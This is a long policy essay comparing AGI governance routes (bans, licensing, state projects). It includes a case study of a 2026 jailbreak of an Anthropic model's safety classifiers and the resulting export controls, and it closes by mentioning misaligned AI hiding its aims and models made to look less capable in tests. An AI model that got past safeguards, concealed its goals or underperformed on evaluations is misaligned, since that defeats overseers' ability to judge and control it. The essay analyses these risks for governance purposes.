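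A ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations is easy to write and fairly easy to check, so it needs less expertise than regulation in its first year. After that, officials have to know how fast training methods are improving. MIRI's draft treaty would also need inspectors who can read training code and compare it with a list of approved techniques, and officials who can judge which research is too dangerous to allow. That is probably more expertise than California needs to enforce SB 53. Over the longer term, a ban needs less expertise only if the government is willing to forbid a lot of harmless work to leave a margin for error.

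A state project needs more knowledge in total than a ban or regulation, but the government could get much of it by taking over the companies' staff. The person in charge doesn't have to be a scientist. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who headed the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), led a committee that made little progress towards an atomic bomb. General Groves, who then ran the Manhattan Project, was an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. He succeeded partly because he was good at choosing experts and settling their disputes.

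Oversight is the harder problem. Under a licensing law, some of the people who understand the models work for the companies and others work for the regulator, so each side can challenge the other. In a state project, nearly all of them might work for the project's leader, and Congress has had no dedicated office for checking technical claims since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

### What makes governments more competent?

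Officials do use evidence when they get it in a usable form. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told a randomly chosen group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than towns whose mayors weren't told. The policy was cheap and faced little opposition, so the effect would probably be smaller for a rule that cost AI companies billions.

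Bringing in specialists can work quickly. After the US government's health insurance website failed at its launch in October 2013, a small group of engineers, some from Silicon Valley, had it working for most users within about two months. The government set up a permanent digital service the following year. In 2025 Trump made that service part of his cost-cutting campaign, and 21 of its staff resigned together.

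Secondments let an agency borrow people it couldn't afford to hire. American law has allowed federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits since 1970. Specialists from AI companies would know more about current models, but an agency would have to keep them away from cases involving their employer. There are only about five frontier developers, so each specialist would be excluded from a large share of the work. Outside auditors can also have divided loyalties, but the measures from the Gujarat experiment could reduce this problem.

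Rules can also set outcomes and let companies decide how to reach them. A regulator might require that AI agents being tested never reach outside networks, without specifying the software. Officials need less knowledge to write such a rule, but somebody still has to check the results. New Zealand adopted a similar building code in the early 1990s, requiring that walls keep water out without prescribing how to build them. Builders tried new designs and materials, inspectors didn't know which ones would fail, and tens of thousands of homes leaked. A 2009 estimate put the cost at about NZ$11 billion. Homeowners could discover and repair the damage, which might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

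McGinnis expects AI itself to help too, by analysing the effects of policies and giving early warning of dangers from new technologies. An understaffed agency could use a model to read thousands of pages of test logs. But it would usually be relying on a system built by one of the companies it regulates to judge whether such systems are trustworthy. The agency could reduce the risk by comparing answers from several developers' models and checking a sample by hand.

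A different kind of learning may make officials less reckless. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". A few weeks later he received a military briefing on how such a war would go. Historians disagree about how much either mattered, but he soon began to speak more urgently about avoiding nuclear war, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Reagan had not learned any physics, and advisers who want a president to take loss of control seriously might likewise do better to show what an escaped AI system could do than to explain how a neural network works.

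## What happened when the US government restricted two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials had about a day to judge a technical claim about a powerful system, so the case is an unusually direct test of their competence.

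### An order without a framework

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mainly about AI and hacking. The White House gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The order says that nothing in the section setting out these measures authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

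The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order didn't define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers stayed out. CAISI, the government's specialist testing body, did not get the central role. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, reports suggested that some officials wanted traditional security agencies to handle national security work on AI.

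Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, nearly two months before the framework was due. There was no official threshold to measure them against and no agreed procedure. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

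The two products use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A "jailbreak" is a way past such safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and found none.

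### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a more limited jailbreak and reported it to the company. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

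Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the first warning was a call at 1 p.m., which gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat".

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter immediately required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

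### Why a rule about foreigners affected Americans

An export control legally restricts sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, usually by requiring a licence. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by sending it a private notice, known as an "is informed" letter. Under American rules on "deemed exports", if an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as sending it to China.

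Lutnick's letter applied both ideas to a chatbot. Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States, but the rule also covered foreigners inside the country, including those on its own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so the only sure way to comply was to shut everyone out. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

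It isn't clear that the law allowed this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use export controls to restrict access to a model. Fable users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers military intelligence uses in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

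The department's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude software in the form that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes work out the original code from it. If sharing that software isn't a deemed export despite this risk, giving access to a model may not be one either, despite the risk of distillation. A small legal technology company raised similar arguments in a lawsuit on June 23.

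### Reckless company or minor finding?

Administration officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports David Sacks as saying that the government had warned the company about the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico account that described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

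Officials had reasons to be nervous. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so the case for selling Fable depended on its safeguards. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* relays a report of the underlying model's hacking ability. Officials had also come to trust Anthropic less. In the spring the government approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

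On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the finding narrow and said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports further tests that supported this, in which three less capable models, one of them Chinese, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to produce code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

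Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has advised on international export controls, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was disproportionate. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, also sided with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners signed an open letter with the slogan "Free Fable". The signatories pointed out that comparable models from other developers stayed on sale.

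The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious the finding was, but it doesn't show whether the company handled the warning well. Anthropic had called its own technology too dangerous to release, and it could have switched Fable off for a few days while everyone checked the finding. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to resist, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

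### Could any developer build unbreakable safeguards?

During the negotiations, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts for this, so the exact wording of the demand is uncertain. If officials meant it literally, no developer could have met it. Many security experts say that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known.

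One difficulty with safeguards is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 63 percent chance of getting through. To cut that chance to 1 percent, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.999 percent of attempts. A model with hundreds of millions of users faces far more than 1,000 attempts.

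Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work, because programmers repair software flaws using the same knowledge that criminals use to exploit them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and security workers were joking about the refusals on launch day. A model that refused every question about software would be very hard to misuse for hacking, but it would be useless to programmers. Reddie warns that a policy assuming perfect control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all.

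A more practical rule would depend on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale with four measures: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. But companies would be grading their own products, so a regulator would need to repeat the tests.

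The administration accepted a safeguard that was far from perfect. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

### Who checked Amazon's report?

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary export licences, did not have to sign off.

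Kessler's answer doesn't settle what CAISI did before the letter went out. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old ones on June 12, either nobody asked CAISI or senior officials overruled it. If it reached that view later, the government acted first and tested afterwards. The NSA had certainly been involved, but its reported push for controls began before Amazon's finding, so that push can't have been based on the finding.

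Most of the people named in accounts of the decision were senior political officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The White House was short of its own AI advisers. Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council, and his colleague Krishnan was due to leave by the end of the month, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

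On June 26 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a standing process for such cases (CNAS (2026)). CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity. This needn't take long, since Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that it had already confirmed other models could do the same things. A prepared agency might have made a rough check before Lutnick sent his letter.

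### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. It also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic.

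The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users around the world on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially on foreigners' access. Anthropic announced a better classifier but no nationality check. The remedy therefore limited what the model would do for any user, although the original rule had restricted who could use it. Nationality seems to have mattered mainly because export law was the quickest tool available.

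### Licensing in all but name

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the June order had stated that it did not require such approval.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

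No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products in an evening. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the voluntary programme is in practice a licensing system, although the two organisations are on opposite sides of American politics.

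The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) again called the arrangement "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's formal position is still, as in the June order, that developers take part voluntarily and need no permit.

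Licensing can make sense as a way to put the burden of proof on developers, but secrecy removes many of its advantages. A company can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president holding this power without published rules, court review or any role for Congress.

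### Unworkable, reckless or neither?

This case supports the critics' first charge, that officials who don't understand AI make unworkable rules. Officials wrote a rule that Anthropic could obey only by cutting off Americans too, and reportedly asked for a safeguard that nobody can build. They also restricted one company's models over abilities that its competitors' models also had.

But ignorance is only part of the explanation. Officials had wanted Fable off the market since at least Friday afternoon, and the letter achieved that, so the rule may have worked as they intended. Congress had never passed a law for recalling a dangerous model, so even a well-informed official who wanted to act that night would have had the same poor legal options.

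The case also complicates the idea that officials can't recognise good advice. Amazon was speaking against its own interests when it reported a fault in a company it partly owned. That was a good reason to believe the jailbreak existed, but it didn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials needed technical staff to assess the danger, and once CAISI and Anthropic's engineers had worked through the evidence, the government reversed itself in less than three weeks.

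Officials mostly erred toward caution, which counts against the second charge, recklessness. An administration that had promised not to interfere with the industry stopped a major product on thin evidence because it feared a catastrophe. A government that always put the race first would be unlikely to do that. But the administration was not consistently cautious. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, points out that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

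The administration's hostility towards Anthropic makes the restrictions harder to interpret. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using them and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI may be justified, questioned whether security was the real motive. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, got a quiet request instead of an ultimatum. Officials may have been favouring OpenAI, they may have learned from the first case, or OpenAI may have been quicker to cooperate, and one episode isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

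### Did anyone become safer?

Fable 5 now blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of this extends existing work, but it could help officials catch a more dangerous flaw next time.

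There is little public evidence that the shutdown itself protected anyone. Criminals who lost Fable for 18 days could still use other models that matched it in Anthropic's tests. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their own software lost access for two weeks or more. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one.

The episode may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's engineers joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who finds a jailbreak will know that reporting it to the government could cause millions of people to lose access to a product, and a developer will have more reason to play down a finding. Both would have less to fear if officials graded reports before acting on them.

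The government's new influence also applies mainly when a company releases a model, so a 30-day inspection might not have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

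## How do the three routes compare?

When the US government pulled two Anthropic models in June 2026, it ended up with a kind of licensing that nobody had planned. Several researchers have compared the three routes to decide in advance which one to choose. Most of them had a favourite before they started, and none had evidence of how an AGI policy turns out, so their reasons matter more than the scores they gave.

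### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on four kinds of harm. The scenarios are a halt, a US national project, light government involvement, and a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
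| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A halt rates at least as well as every other scenario in all four columns, so anyone who accepts these ratings can choose it without weighing one harm against another. A national project rates no better than the threat of sabotage in any column.

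The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments and represent the views of MIRI's technical governance team, not the whole institute. The ratings for a halt apply to one that governments have already put in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but that difficulty doesn't raise any of the halt's risk ratings. A halt that several countries secretly ignored would deserve worse ratings.

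Other writers would probably change several entries. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter dangerous projects, so they would lower its risk of war. Aschenbrenner would lower the national project's risk of losing control, because he thinks a single command with a comfortable lead could slow down. Forethought is less worried about misaligned AI, so it might lower every rating for that risk but leave the national project's lock-in rating high. A sceptic about bans could raise the halt's risk of war, since MIRI's draft treaty lets members bomb a forbidden project as a last resort.

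The table also has no row for strict regulation, such as licensing or a legal limit on the pace of research. This would fall somewhere between light government involvement and a halt.

### Companies with foreign shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) favours regulated companies in his working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. In his model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors anywhere could buy shares. Foreign governments could buy them too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government could still block unsafe products or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom thinks the existing industry roughly fits this model.

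He compares it with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, on Intelsat and on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He judges each mainly by how widely it would share profits and influence, whether the people who now hold power would accept it, and whether anyone could set it up in time.

On sharing, Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The gap is small, and the comparison makes the companies look better than it should, because a few people hold the controlling stakes in some of them, such as Alphabet and Meta.

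Bostrom thinks a CERN for AGI would struggle to prevent theft because its staff would come from all over the world, and that it might be too slow to compete. An Intelsat for AGI would need a treaty, which takes time to negotiate and which the United States might later break. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear technology the two countries had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating. Foreign shareholders, by contrast, can sue in American courts under the Constitution's protection of property.

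When the paper appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that it seemed to let half a dozen companies carry on as they were. Bostrom replied that governments would still regulate them, so either the company or its host government could veto a dangerous system, whereas a Manhattan-style project has only one veto.

The company's veto has little effect when there are several companies because, as Bostrom observes, a competitor may sell what one company holds back. The veto would be stronger if there were only one company, but then the government would have to suppress or merge the others, which brings the model close to a state project. Bostrom takes no side between one company and several. He also expects very fast progress to outrun ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company or oversee it continuously.

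The model doesn't end the race with China either. Bostrom thinks letting rivals invest might make them a little less eager to race, but that this is "certainly not enough" to make them give up their own projects. The paper compares ways of building AGI and, as he told readers, doesn't address whether AGI is desirable, so it offers little argument against a ban.

### How hard is alignment, and how soon is AGI?

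*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies that roughly match a regulated industry, a state project and a worldwide moratorium, without picking an overall winner. In its version of regulation, governments also promote defensive technology, such as better protection against hackers and engineered diseases. Katzke also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against racing to superintelligence.

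They think the best strategy depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how many years remain before AI can do any remote worker's job. They judge outcomes by three priorities, in a fixed order: avoiding extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, then avoiding permanent authoritarian rule, then keeping the future open to moral and political change. This table summarizes their conclusions.

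| | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | State project, or a moratorium if AGI is extremely close | Regulation | Regulation |
| Moderate difficulty | State project or moratorium | Strong regulation, sometimes a state project | Regulation |
| Very hard alignment | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least below 10 years | Regulation |

Regulation needs time to work, but it adds the fewest dangers of its own, so Martin and colleagues treat it as the default. If time is short, dangerous AI could spread before defences are ready, which makes a single controlled project more attractive. If alignment is close to impossible, a lead in building AGI is worthless because any country's AGI would turn on everyone. They call the contest for that lead a "suicide race".

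Martin and colleagues don't think that very hard alignment favours a moratorium when AGI is decades away. Researchers might find safer kinds of AI in that time, they argue, and campaigners who pushed for a ban too early could waste political support they would need later.

The comparison assumes that governments could carry out any of the three strategies and that the reader has no prior preference. But Martin and colleagues think a moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt and regulation the easiest. They also warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none if it slowed the most careful developers more than the others.

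To use the table, a government would need to know which row it is in, and nobody knows that. People also disagree about which column applies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median estimate of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). That would put the world in the first column, which doesn't include regulation.

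### Plan A and its alternatives

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project set out its recommendation in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sets out this plan and its alternatives.

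- **Plan A:** the United States and China slow down under a joint agreement.
- **Plan B:** the United States sabotages other countries' projects to buy time.
- **Plan C:** the leading developer spends its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** developers race to superintelligence.
- **Plan S:** governments shut everything down.

Plan A combines regulation with a temporary ban. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but they would publish their research methods, and both governments would raise a common capability limit in steps. In the mid-2030s they would pause development once AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment before allowing anything stronger.

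Kokotajlo estimates that even under Plan A there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In the present race, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control. He and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. It can still be worth promoting, because if the race carried a 50 percent risk, every percentage point added to Plan A's chance of happening would cut the overall risk by about a third of a point.

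These figures come from people promoting the plan, and they depend on superintelligence being close and extremely powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz disagrees but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A.

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown because it doubts that a shutdown would last. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, notes that arms control agreements break down. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal little more than two years after it took effect, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He adds that inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the project calculates that these could produce a dangerous AI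 after somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary hardware would also keep improving during that time.

MIRI's Nate Soares takes nearly the opposite view. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of the plans, though the political motives for doing so are strong.

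### A worked comparison

The disagreements are easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose a ban that holds leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a ban that fails leaves 30 percent, and regulation leaves 20 percent. If the ban holds with probability h, its overall risk is

5h + 30(1 − h) = 30 − 25h.

This is below 20 when h is above 40 percent. The next table changes one number at a time.

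| Changed assumption | Who might believe it | The ban is better if it holds with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Regulation leaves 10% | Someone who trusts licensing and outside tests | 80% |
| Regulation leaves 28% | Someone who expects mostly paperwork | 8% |
| A failed ban leaves 50% | Someone who expects reckless developers to take over | 67% |
| A failed ban leaves 22% | Someone who thinks even a leaky ban slows most work | 12% |
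| A ban that holds leaves 15% | Someone who doubts that people would use the time well | 67% |

Two people can agree on how likely a ban is to hold and still disagree about whether to have one, because much of the argument is about how well regulation works and what happens after a ban fails.

In the same example, suppose a state project leaves a 10 percent risk if it gains a long lead and uses it to slow down, and 35 percent if it only provokes a faster race. The project is then better than regulation if its chance of going well is above 60 percent. If the project and the ban each have a 50 percent chance of success, the project leaves a risk of 22.5 percent and the ban 17.5 percent. These figures don't show what kind of catastrophe each route risks, and someone who fears dictatorship more than accidents would give the project higher risk figures.

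### What the ranking depends on

The difficulty of alignment affects every number in the example. If researchers can solve alignment with a few more years of work, a pause or a long lead is very valuable. If they can't solve it for generations, regulation and a state project only delay the same disaster, and the choice depends on whether a ban could last that long. If present methods are nearly good enough, a ban mostly delays AI's benefits, and the main concerns become misuse and concentration of power.

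A ban's chance of holding depends on how long it has to last. If it has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 60 percent, which passes the 40 percent test. It would still pass at 17 years but fail at 18, and its chance of lasting 30 years is 21 percent. This calculation is too harsh, since it counts a ban that collapses in its final year as a failure even though the ban provided nearly all the time people wanted. Still, the calculation shows why MIRI, which thinks the work may take decades, needs a much sturdier agreement than the AI Futures Project does.

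Better verification lowers the yearly chance of collapse. According to *Introducing Plan A*, equipment to show each side what the other's data centres are doing would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. That is a small sum for governments, and engineers can test whether the equipment works, so this uncertainty would be among the cheapest to reduce.

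The size of a country's lead matters most for a state project, which has to get far enough ahead to slow down safely. It also limits how much regulation a country can impose alone. Kokotajlo and others think Chinese progress largely follows American progress. If they are right, strict domestic rules would shrink the lead less than their opponents fear, and a state project that sped up American research might also speed up China's.

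The worked example holds the risk under regulation at 20 percent however capable officials are, but in practice a government that can't enforce a licence probably can't enforce a ban either. Suppose instead that good government would leave a 5 percent risk under a ban and 10 percent under regulation, while bad government would leave 30 and 25 percent. The ban is then better only if good government is more likely than not. Doubts about officials' competence still weaken the case for a ban, but much less than they would if the risk under regulation didn't depend on competence.

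All three routes are harder if AGI is close, because governments would have less time to negotiate a treaty, hire inspectors or merge laboratories. Martin and colleagues recommend a moratorium partly for cases in which AGI is very close, when governments would have the least time to arrange one.

### One route after another

Governments can gradually turn reporting rules into licensing and then into a ban, so they don't have to commit to one route at the start. Belfield describes audits that would be useful at every stage, including for enforcing a ban. Auditors could check for undeclared training runs, without learning what anyone was computing, by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run.

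In the worked example, suppose a ban imposed today had only a 30 percent chance of holding. It would leave a risk of 22.5 percent, compared with 20 percent under regulation. If a few years of reporting and audits raised a later ban's chance of holding to 60 percent, that ban would leave a risk of 15 percent. Regulating first and banning afterwards would then be the best choice, as long as the chance of a catastrophe before the ban was below about 6 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is two years away might put that chance much higher, and would then want to start with the ban even if it was likely to fail.

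Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. The early steps he favours include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts into government and limiting how much computing power companies spend on research. One version of this limit would reserve 80 percent of a company's computing power for customers. Each of these steps would do some good even if China refused.

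The order in which a government tries these routes matters because some steps are hard to undo. Martin and colleagues think a government could move from regulation to either a moratorium, by tightening its rules, or a state project. Moving back from a state project would be much harder, since other countries would have started racing by then and would have little reason to trust an offer to stop. They consider a move from a moratorium to a state project infeasible.

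Some work would help on any route. Barnett and Scher call a national project reckless, but they think research on preventing the spread of dangerous AI would help both a project and a halt. A government unsure which route it will need could start by securing model weights and better estimating what rivals can do.

Regulating first isn't fully reversible either. In the meantime, companies release open-weight models that nobody can recall and discover training methods that make a later halt cheaper to violate. Customers and investors also come to depend on the next model, so a halt would cost them more each year it is delayed.

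To limit this problem, governments could agree in advance on a moratorium that takes effect when a specified event occurs, as Martin and colleagues suggest. Their examples include AI that can fully replace human scientists, and the first human death that a misaligned AI deliberately causes. Companies would find it harder to dispute a trigger that had been agreed early. But if a misaligned system hid its aims, as Kokotajlo fears, a trigger that depends on visible misbehaviour would not go off in time. A trigger tied to what AI can do, such as replacing scientists, would be safer, though developers would have an incentive to make their models look less capable in tests.
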